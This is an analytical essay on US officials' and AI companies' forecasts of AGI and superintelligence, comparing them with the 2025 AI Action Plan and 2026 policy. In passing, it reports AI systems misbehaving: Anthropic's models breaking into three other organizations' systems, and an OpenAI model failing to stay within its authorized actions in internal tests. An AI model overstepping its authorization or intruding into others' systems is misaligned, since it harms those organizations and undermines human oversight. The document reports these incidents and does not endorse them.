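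He added that models still could not set their own goals, and that people had to repeatedly prompt them and check their work before a business got any value. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". He also thought open-source models could provide 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, leaving room for many suppliers. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) presented his main point as being that competition was spreading power among companies, making it unlikely that one model would dominate.

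His three facts show that no takeoff had happened by August 2025, but they are poor evidence about whether one was coming. People who believe in recursive self-improvement also expect a close race until AI systems begin to speed up AI research, so observing one should barely change anyone's mind. His point about models needing constant supervision is better evidence, because a model that needs a person to check every step can't speed up research very much, but it was also the point most likely to go out of date.

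Sacks conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change." Tyler Cowen, the economist who reposted the text on Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks. Cowen was very pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks in the White House, was blunter. That same month he wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. The post is very clear evidence of what he believed, but one disappointing product launch can't prove that AGI isn't imminent, since a company may have chosen to release a cheaper model.

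These two statements matter more than most in the table because Sacks was one of three officials responsible for the Action Plan. He later opposed a bill that would have let Congress block chip sales to China, which is consistent with his stated belief that no company or country will pull far ahead. Someone who believes that has little reason to fear selling older chips to a rival.

A year later, Sacks argued differently. By then he had left his White House post to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. In January 2026 he had warned that pessimism could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). On 14 September, after the summer's break-ins and Amodei's call to slow down, he told CBS that the alarm was "becoming a panic", that political actors had a reason to stir up fear before an election, and that China would "race ahead" if American companies stopped.

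CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* also quotes Sacks's advice to the companies: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He now argued that the risks were manageable and that managing them was the developers' job, and he did not repeat his claim that a rapid takeoff was not happening. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he says it makes no sense to run a frontier AI company if one thinks that frontier AI will end humanity. A person could make these arguments about who should act regardless of when they expected superintelligence. Sacks may still have thought it was distant, but the interview is weaker evidence of that view than his post.

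### Officials who talk about the race without a forecast

Michael Kratsios has given nearly the same speech for more than a year. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States would not let the United Nations dictate its AI policy, according to *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring column from the Lexington Institute. In New Delhi in February 2026, he recalled Vance's effort in Paris to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). At the same event he said "we totally reject global governance of AI," according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

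When he returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, he said that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". Apart from the last word, this closely repeats his sentence from New Delhi. He also said that "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" would secure a prosperous future. News' *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) also reports his view that recent safety measures had left no reason to pause development. Nations can adopt only something that is already for sale, so he must have meant AI in general, not machines far beyond the best humans, and his remarks were ordinary administration policy.

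Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project in March 2025, when he was new to the job, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). He gave no timeline for AI progress.

In December 2025, Emil Michael announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's. "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance," he said. The remark is no sign that he expects superintelligence. Taken literally, it describes a contest for a decisive advantage, but he made it about a tool for tasks like drafting memos.

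Jay Clayton made a more careful case for being first. When Trump chose him to lead the new task force on AI, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he also said that coming second would increase both "identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. The unidentified risks could include a rival's superintelligence or a new kind of cyberattack, either of which would worry an intelligence chief.

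His other interviews suggest that he mainly had the cyberattack in mind. After the task force's first meeting, he told CNBC that America must stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Iran and North Korea have capable hackers, but few people, if any, expect either country to build a superintelligence before the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* quotes him saying that superintelligence "amplifies" existing threats to computer networks, power and water.

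Clayton had also compared AI to aviation in an interview on 30 September, four days before Trump announced the appointment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said the government had promoted both flying and safety "at the same time" and would do so again. Aviation had many winners, and regulators had decades to learn from crashes. Someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would probably choose a comparison in which regulators had less time. But Clayton is a lawyer with no background in technology, and he may just have picked a familiar example of successful regulation.

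### The drafter of the Action Plan

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Action Plan, worked in the White House science office from April to August 2025, leaving soon after the Plan appeared. He takes superintelligence much more seriously than the Plan does. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast in December 2025, he said some form of it was very likely to arrive in under 20 years. He considered AI use in bioweapons research a real threat and worried about the power of AI companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion. Even so, he argued against broad AI regulation at that stage.

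"Under 20 years" covers both 2028 and 2044, so it doesn't commit him to the superintelligence premise. Suppose that "very likely" means 80 percent, and that the chance is the same every year (both are assumptions, and Ball may well think that some years are likelier than others). The chance that superintelligence arrives within three years is then

1 − 0.2^(3/20) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. That is far too low to justify building a whole national strategy on its arrival, but easily high enough to justify cheap precautions.

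The Plan's mix of a few precautions and many ordinary measures looks much like what someone with those odds might write. Ball's views therefore make it more plausible that somebody chose the precautions with very powerful AI in mind, as Zvi Mowshowitz suspected. They don't prove it, because Ball's worry about bioweapons would be reason enough to test models for weapons risks.

As a staff drafter, Ball also had to write a presidential strategy that his superiors and the agencies would accept. Three officials had to sign the introduction, including Sacks, who called AGI overhyped later that summer. Sacks seems very unlikely to have approved a passage that said superintelligence was coming. Ball could therefore have written much the same document even if he had been certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

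### Buchanan and Sullivan on AGI

Ben Buchanan, special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, spoke about AGI much more directly. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein what he expected. Buchanan gave the usual definition of AGI, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He wasn't sure such a system would arrive in the next four years or so, but he expected something close to it, with very broad abilities, some of them better than a human's. He thought such systems would have profound economic, military and intelligence uses, and that American security depended on leading in AI.

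Buchanan's forecast is close to the premise that superintelligence is near, although he was forecasting AGI and did not say that superintelligence would quickly follow. It also allows a rare comparison between a policy text and the expectations of an official behind it. Buchanan was in charge of AI policy in the White House when Biden signed the 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which, like the Action Plan, avoids the term AGI. So at least one government left the term out of its main document even though a senior official expected AGI soon.

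Buchanan's forecast may have shown up instead in the memorandum's tests for early recursive self-improvement. If officials who expect AGI tend to ask for such tests, their absence from the Action Plan is stronger evidence of what officials expect than the missing word is.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not commit to a single forecast. When he introduced the memorandum in October 2024, he said the government had to be ready for the whole range of possibilities for where AI would be in 2025, 2027 and 2030. In January 2025, days before leaving office, he told Axios the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

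A year later he set out his reasoning in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Tal Feldman, "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence." They asked whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will remain uneven and limited, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they argued for an overall strategy that would hold up across them. No Trump official has published anything comparable, and a reader of the Action Plan can't tell which of the eight worlds its signatories thought they were in.

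### How far to trust the statements

All of these people were speaking to an audience, and their interests may have influenced what they said. Sacks is a technology investor, Vance may want to run for president, and Clayton had just accepted a job from a man who calls AI warnings a hoax. Most of the remarks were also answers to other questions, such as whether to pause AI development or whether robots will take people's jobs, so a speaker who gave no date for AGI may never have had to think of one.

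Some changes in officials' statements between 2025 and late 2026 are more likely to reflect events than forecasts. On 29 September 2026, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. By late November, Bessent was describing an understanding between the two leaders on keeping people involved in military decisions. A summit took place between those dates, and presidents usually want summits to produce agreements.

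The public record is also biased by who speaks and when. Sacks and Krishnan, the serving officials who discussed the timing of AGI most plainly, said that it was not near. Buchanan and Ball gave their forecasts after they had left government. An official who privately expects superintelligence in three years has reasons to keep quiet while in office, because saying so would alarm the public, invite demands for regulation, and contradict the president.

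Take the eight Trump officials in the table other than Ball and suppose, purely for illustration, that four of them privately expect superintelligence soon and four do not. If a skeptic in office has an even chance of saying so in public and a believer has one chance in ten, then on average two of the four skeptics will speak up. The chance that none of the believers does is

0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. Two public skeptics and no public believers, which is what the table shows, would therefore be an unremarkable result even in an evenly divided administration. The silence of the other six is very weak evidence that they agree with Sacks.

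## What AI companies forecast and what they asked the government for

Officials in office have said little about when they expect AGI, but one company gave the White House a date in writing before the Action Plan existed. On 6 February 2025, the White House science office asked the public what the Plan should contain, with a deadline of 15 March. It later published 10,068 responses, which are listed on *Comments Received in Response to*, a page run by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The companies gave reasons for most of their requests, and in July the drafters gave reasons for most of what they adopted, so comparing the two shows which reasons made it into policy.

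### A date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic (2025) told the science office on 6 March that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By "powerful AI" it meant systems that could do all of the following:

- match or exceed the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use any interface available to a person working at a computer
- work through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks
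- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

This falls between AGI and superintelligence. It may be close to superintelligence in practice, since Anthropic compared the result to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a country of laureates could do things that no single laureate could.

Anthropic worded the forecast in three ways. The submission's "could emerge as soon as" gives an earliest plausible date, and someone who saw only a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027 could have written it. Elsewhere, the submission says powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which is much firmer but allows until January 2029. Anthropic's public announcement also used "will", but with an earlier date: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." That deadline falls well before the other two. People who quote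 this sentence as Anthropic's advice to the government overstate what the submission said.

The other companies were vaguer. OpenAI (2025) wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence", without defining AGI or giving a date. The closest it came to evidence was three "scaling principles". The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys one step of intelligence, the next step costs $100 billion. The second is that the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, which partly offsets the first. The third is that computers now beat humans at a new test within one or two years, down from twenty. Together they suggest rapid progress and very high spending, and much of OpenAI's submission is about electricity, capital and data.

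Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentioned AGI once, citing "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for the government to work with industry on safeguards for the most capable models. Google also complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks.

Meta shared its submission with the technology newsletter Platformer. As quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta mostly argued for the right to publish open models. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also wanted federal agencies to use such models wherever possible.

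### The requests and what became of the reasons

The table compares the companies' main requests with the Plan.

| Request | Who asked and why | In the Plan? | Did the reason survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More power | Anthropic: 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027, because training one frontier model will take about 5. OpenAI: to compete with China and create jobs. Google: supply is the main limit on growth | Mostly. Faster permits and federal land, but no target in gigawatts | Competition and jobs did. The forecast about training did not |
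| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic: restrict the H20 and small unlicensed orders, to slow rivals' work on powerful AI | Partly. Location checks and controls on components, but nothing on the H20 | Only as a general economic and military reason |
| Easier exports to friends | OpenAI: so that the world builds on American AI. Google: existing rules burden American cloud companies | Yes | Yes |
| Government testing | Anthropic: dramatic advances are likely within two to four years. OpenAI and Google: voluntary tests for national security risks | Yes, led by CAISI | The weapons risks did. The timetable did not |
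| Preemption of state laws | OpenAI: 781 state bills could slow American firms and help China. Google: a patchwork would slow frontier development | Partly. States with burdensome rules could lose federal money | Yes |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Anthropic: a "top" priority, to give strategic warning | Yes, but without that rank | As ordinary national security |
| Better data on jobs | Anthropic: a "country of geniuses" will transform the economy | Yes, including a research hub | No. The drafters said that AI would complement workers |
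| Freedom to publish open models | Meta, in Platformer: otherwise Chinese companies will set the standard | Yes | Yes |
| Legal right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google and Meta: China will use such data anyway, or AI needs it to learn | No | Not applicable |

*America's AI Action Plan* adopted much of what Anthropic wanted but left out its forecast. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and it again asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development. The reasons OpenAI, Google and Meta gave were mostly about markets and China, so the plan's drafters could use them almost unchanged.

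The clearest omission from the power request is the target of 50 gigawatts by 2027, enough for ten training clusters of the size Anthropic expected. Permits pass the removal test easily, but the target depends on a specific forecast of how fast models will grow. That forecast isn't quite the superintelligence premise, because a company could expect ever larger models and only moderately better products. Still, a government that shared Anthropic's expectations would have had good reason to keep the deadline. The drafters were ambitious about power in other ways. IAPP's *AI in every home* found that they went further on permitting than the commenters had suggested.

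Anthropic asked for controls on the H20. It granted that the chip was worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training, but said it was excellent at generating text, which newer training methods require in huge quantities. OpenAI suggested controls on chips for the same uses without naming the H20. Of all the requests, the one to control the H20 follows most directly from a belief that superintelligence is near. The government kept such controls in place for only about three months, until the month the Plan was published.

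The administration later went well beyond the Plan on state laws. Under the Plan, states kept the right to pass "prudent laws" that are not too restrictive, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*. In the December 2025 order, Trump sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Ropes & Gray doubted in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) that his legal theories would survive in court, and OpenAI had pointed out in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. In the Federal Register text, Trump justifies the order on grounds of national security, economic security and "dominance across many domains", much the same argument OpenAI had made nine months earlier.

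The drafters omitted copyright as well as AGI, even though OpenAI had claimed that if Chinese developers could train on everything and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called this absurd, and it was the most dramatic claim about the race in any of the submissions. The drafters evidently avoided some contentious subjects even when a company cited rivalry with China, so omitting AGI does not necessarily mean that they rejected Anthropic's forecast.

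The Plan's omission of AGI cannot be explained by nobody having raised the subject. Anthropic had submitted its forecast, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* gave three reasons for urgency: competition with China, barriers to adopting AI, and the unique nature of AGI. The paper also acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how imminent and severe the risks were, and called for policies that would work in many scenarios. The drafters built much of the Plan around the first two reasons and did not mention the third.

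### The other ten thousand comments

Most people who wrote to the science office were worried about copyright. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), about 93 percent of the responses came from individuals, and about 95 percent of those concerned copyright, often from the point of view of artists. IFP used AI to sort the comments. It identified 721 responses from organizations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from the full set.

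Frontier developers wrote more than other organizations about infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries. They tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and the collection of evidence about AI's risks. This is somewhat surprising because they thought they might soon build the most dangerous technology in history, but it is to be expected from companies addressing a president who disliked regulation.

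Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) reached a similar result by a different method in *The People Have Spoken*. They read 45 responses closely and had a language model assign each usable comment to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. Frontier laboratories and internet platforms tended to be accelerationist. Safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry, though Anthropic was a notable exception.

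The labels are rough. The two models the researchers compared agreed on the worldview about 85 percent of the time. The instructions also told the model to label anyone who stressed American leadership in international competition a "national security hawk", so a company worried about losing control of AI could have received that label by describing its worry in terms the White House liked. A writer at Platformer, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought Anthropic was framing its concerns this way.

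Platformer also reported that "safety" appeared only once in each of the OpenAI and Google submissions, but OpenAI used the word at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in connection with standards and foreign regulators. None of those passages concerns a machine that escapes human control, so the miscount doesn't undermine the newsletter's broader point.

### Forecasts in late 2026

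By autumn 2026, the companies' forecasts had become more specific and focused more on AI that does AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

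These are company figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of progress, because the idea behind a successful experiment may take only ten lines. But a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is large enough that a good deal of error in the ratings would not erase it.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, noted that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March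 2028. It may miss this target, but the target shows what the company is organizing itself to do.

An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the models have since improved. But the agents failed at research judgment, which a company's count of merged code would not measure.

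Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given the most usable forecast because his includes probabilities. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he puts the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei was describing a process that still involves people, so his statement is compatible with Clark's forecast.

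In a paper that same month, more than 20 researchers wrote more tentatively that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported. Alexandr Wang described a machine a thousand times more capable than humans but gave no date.

A simple calculation shows how such dates can come about. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave at least 16 hours for a version of Claude that it had tested in March. Anthropic says this length doubles roughly every four months. If a six-month research project takes 1,000 working hours, getting there requires

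log₂(1,000 / 16) ≈ 6 doublings

or 24 months, which leads to March 2028. At the slower pace that METR found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, the same six doublings would take until September 2029.

This reasoning has several problems. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the starting point is uncertain. An AI that finishes a project in half of its attempts is also well short of replacing a research team, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. If the forecasters all rely on the same trend, their agreement on 2028 is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

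### Differences of definition and of date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, got a very different answer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that happening at all was 80 percent. Treating these medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

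0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent, so even 2050 is earlier than the date by which this person would think AGI more likely than not.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The Institute's AGI has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Anthropic's powerful AI only has to reach the top in *most* disciplines. A single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the first by years without affecting the second. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has to pass harder tests, in October 2032. The stricter definition adds about four years, which is only a fraction of the gap between 2028 and 2050.

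Clark forecasts a different event, in which an AI designs and trains its successor. Such an AI might be very bad at negotiating a divorce settlement, so it could arrive by 2028 without meeting the Institute's definition. But anyone who accepts both his 60 percent and a median of 2050 must think that two decades might separate the automation of AI research from the automation of all other desk work. Clark's colleagues expect the first to bring the second fairly quickly. This old dispute about recursive self-improvement and its bottlenecks is probably the largest disagreement between the two groups, apart from their differing definitions.

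Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, extending METR's trend line is a mistake, because progress will stall until somebody develops a different kind of system. But the stall would have to start soon. The Institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That doesn't prove the companies right, because a forecast of 2050 moved ten years earlier would still be far from 2028.

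### Who gains from which forecast

AI companies have an interest in predicting rapid progress because such forecasts attract investors and recruits and make customers afraid of being left behind. People who doubt the forecasts have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and a company facing new safety rules would benefit if lawmakers thought that dangerous AI was decades away.

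The companies' requests in 2025 mostly suited their businesses. Google, which rents out computing power, objected to export rules that burden cloud companies. OpenAI, which faced a copyright suit from the New York Times, wanted a right to train on copyrighted work. Meta gave its models away and wanted no restrictions on doing so. Anthropic's request for chip controls also did little harm to its business, since it sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers. Safety testing had commercial uses too. Google hoped that foreign governments would accept American test results so that it could "test once, run everywhere".

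In one passage, Anthropic went against its immediate interest by writing that developers, including itself, should be required to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks. Some readers may think this requirement would burden a well-funded laboratory less than its rivals. Still, the proposal is modest evidence that Anthropic believed its own forecast. It is better evidence than the request for electricity, which every AI company would have made whatever it believed.

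### From racing to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of these. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

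OpenAI's stated position had changed the most. In March 2025 it asked for a partnership with the government on a "purely voluntary" basis. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported, it called for mandatory national rules. The change is smaller than it looks, because a single national standard could also give OpenAI the relief from state laws that it already wanted. Vance had proposals of this kind in mind when he suspected the companies of wanting a cartel, and an agreement among leading firms to slow down would indeed protect their lead over anyone outside it.

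Some of the companies' actions are harder to dismiss because they were expensive. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September, and later in September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. A company gives up revenue when it holds back a finished product. But OpenAI was reacting to misbehavior that had already happened, and a company with no view on superintelligence might have done the same.

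In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is the racing argument applied to a single firm, and it helps explain why Amodei asked for coordination. The White House Accord, which he signed 17 days after his essay appeared, provided for outside evaluators but did not limit the pace of AI development.

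In March 2025, Anthropic used its forecast to argue for more electricity, tighter chip controls and a longer American lead. In September 2026, Amodei used much the same forecast, with nearly the same expected date, to argue for slowing down. Between those dates, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three other organizations.

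## Explanations of the gap and what follows from each

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027. Four months later, the administration published an action plan that did not mention AGI. At least five explanations could account for this gap. Several may be true, for different officials or at different times, but each would leave different evidence in the record.

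### Officials heard the forecasts and disbelieved them

If officials simply didn't believe the companies, we would expect them to have seen the forecasts, rejected them, and chosen policies that suit a long contest. In 2025 they did all of this. Anthropic had put its forecast date in writing, Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Sacks and Krishnan publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. The administration then let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

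Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects the disbelief to the chip sales. If the race is not to AGI, the United States has much less reason to cut off China's supply of chips, and a country wins by spreading its own technology as widely as possible. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack."

An official who dismissed Anthropic's date was not necessarily uninformed, since the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also expected AGI later, in 2050.

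Disbelief explains the gap less well in 2026. Only two serving officials gave reasons for their disbelief, both in August 2025, and nobody in the administration seems to have repeated those reasons after the companies reported that AI was doing a growing share of their research. By that September, Sacks was arguing about who should control the risks. If disbelief still guided policy, someone would probably have responded to the new figures.

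### Government lags behind the technology

People who expect superintelligence often assume that governments will catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that the American government will "eventually" take advanced AI seriously and that China "will wake up". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a reason for the delay: policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

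A government that lags would probably respond to incidents and ignore forecasts, and that is a fair description of Washington in 2026. Trump ordered cyber tests after models had become good at hacking, and he signed the Accord after companies' agents had broken into other organizations.

But a government that was only lagging should still move forward, and the American government moved backwards between 2024 and 2025. According to Transformer, key officials under Biden became more and more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, and the ideas that it was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first to build it would dominate became popular in policy circles. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden asked for tests for an early form of recursive self-improvement, but the Action Plan included no such request. The government seems to have lost some of its understanding when Biden's officials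 left.

Their replacements knew the industry. Krishnan had been a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and software for AI. Ignorance of developments in Silicon Valley therefore does not explain why the Plan leaves out AGI.

Two reports due in early 2027, one from the Pentagon's committee on AGI and the other from the Super Intelligence Force, should help test this explanation. If the government is catching up, the reports should deal with AI systems that do AI research, since companies have now published figures on this. If they cover only hackers and fraud, disbelief will seem a more likely explanation.

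### Officials believe the forecasts but keep quiet

Biden's government is an example of how officials can believe AGI is near without saying so in official policy. The government avoided the term AGI in its memorandum, even though Buchanan expected something close to it soon. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The government's actions matched its private concerns. It restricted chip exports to China from 2022 onwards, which Transformer attributes partly to a fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

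Officials can leave the belief that superintelligence is near out of a document and still act on it. But under Trump, most of their actions suggest that they don't hold this belief. Officials approved 879,000 AI chips for China, encouraged companies to publish the weights of their models, and gave the Genesis Mission ten years to double the productivity of research. If they did hold the belief and were only being discreet, they must have disguised it with decisions that would be disastrous if it were true.

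Trump also put the term "superintelligence" on every government website, which he probably would not have done if he secretly expected superintelligence and wanted to avoid frightening voters or rivals.

Some officials may still be keeping quiet, and nobody outside government can rule out classified work. But secrecy is the weakest of the five explanations for the administration as a whole.

### People with different beliefs agreed on the same measures

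An official who wants construction jobs and one who expects superintelligence in 2028 can both support a new power plant, and neither has to persuade the other. If the policy came about this way, we would expect officials to agree broadly on measures that suit everybody, rarely discuss their ultimate reasons, and quarrel openly where their different beliefs call for opposite measures.

Electricity and chips fit this pattern quite well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wanted more power, and the Plan included most of what they asked for. The companies split on chips. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia called controls "misguided" and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted them, Transformer reports. The government was divided too. The Commerce Department licensed chip sales to China, while Mast's committee voted overwhelmingly to restrict them.

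However, the dispute over chip sales could have happened without anybody thinking about superintelligence. Most lawmakers who opposed the sales gave military and industrial reasons, so the dispute may have been between security hawks and exporters. This explanation also takes very little evidence to support, because almost any long government document contains measures that different people wanted for different reasons.

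This explanation is most convincing on a smaller point, why the Plan includes a few precautions that people worried about superintelligence would want. Ball, who drafted much of the Plan, took superintelligence seriously and Sacks did not, but both could accept research on AI control.

### The companies' forecasts are inflated

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer relays. If later forecasts were also sales pitches, the gap is unsurprising, because officials were right to discount them.

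If AI forecasts are inflated, they should tend to come with requests for money or favors, and forecasters with less to gain should give later dates. Both are true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that presenting AGI as a geopolitical contest justifies aggressive investment and helps companies shape policy in their own favor. The new official name may also help them. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* relays University of Washington computer scientist Pedro Domingos's comment that developers have every interest in calling their products super, but that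 this is "just marketing".

Having a stake in a forecast doesn't make it false or insincere. Aschenbrenner may have started the fund because he believed his own essay. The best evidence that forecasters are sincere is that they act against their own interests, and the companies have sometimes done this, as when OpenAI shelved a release.

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay whose title likens talk of AGI to a belief in the end times, calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". On this view, the forecasters may be sincere and still be wrong, so evidence of their sincerity would not make their dates more accurate.

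The skeptics in government also had interests. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Someone who discounts a forecast of AGI by 2027 because the forecaster profits from it should also discount a denial from someone who profits from exports and light regulation.

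The evidence suggests that most of the 2025 record reflects senior officials' disbelief that superintelligence was near, along with the influence of a few contributors who looked further ahead. Suspicion of the companies' motives probably added to this disbelief, as it did when Vance accused them of wanting a cartel. Policy lag explains more of the 2026 record, because incidents that year led officials to act on dangers they had shown little interest in when those dangers were only forecast.

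### Has Washington chosen to race to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has written about the dangers of race talk since at least 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), he and Cave looked for ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration instead. He has since called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that American companies are the ones racing, mostly against each other.

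China's own plans give him a good deal of support. According to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper he co-wrote, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. The government has also made no concerted attempt to centralize the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would require.

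But China said in its March 2026 five-year plan that it would explore paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Matthew Johnson took the opposite view to Ó hÉigeartaigh in "AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy" (2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

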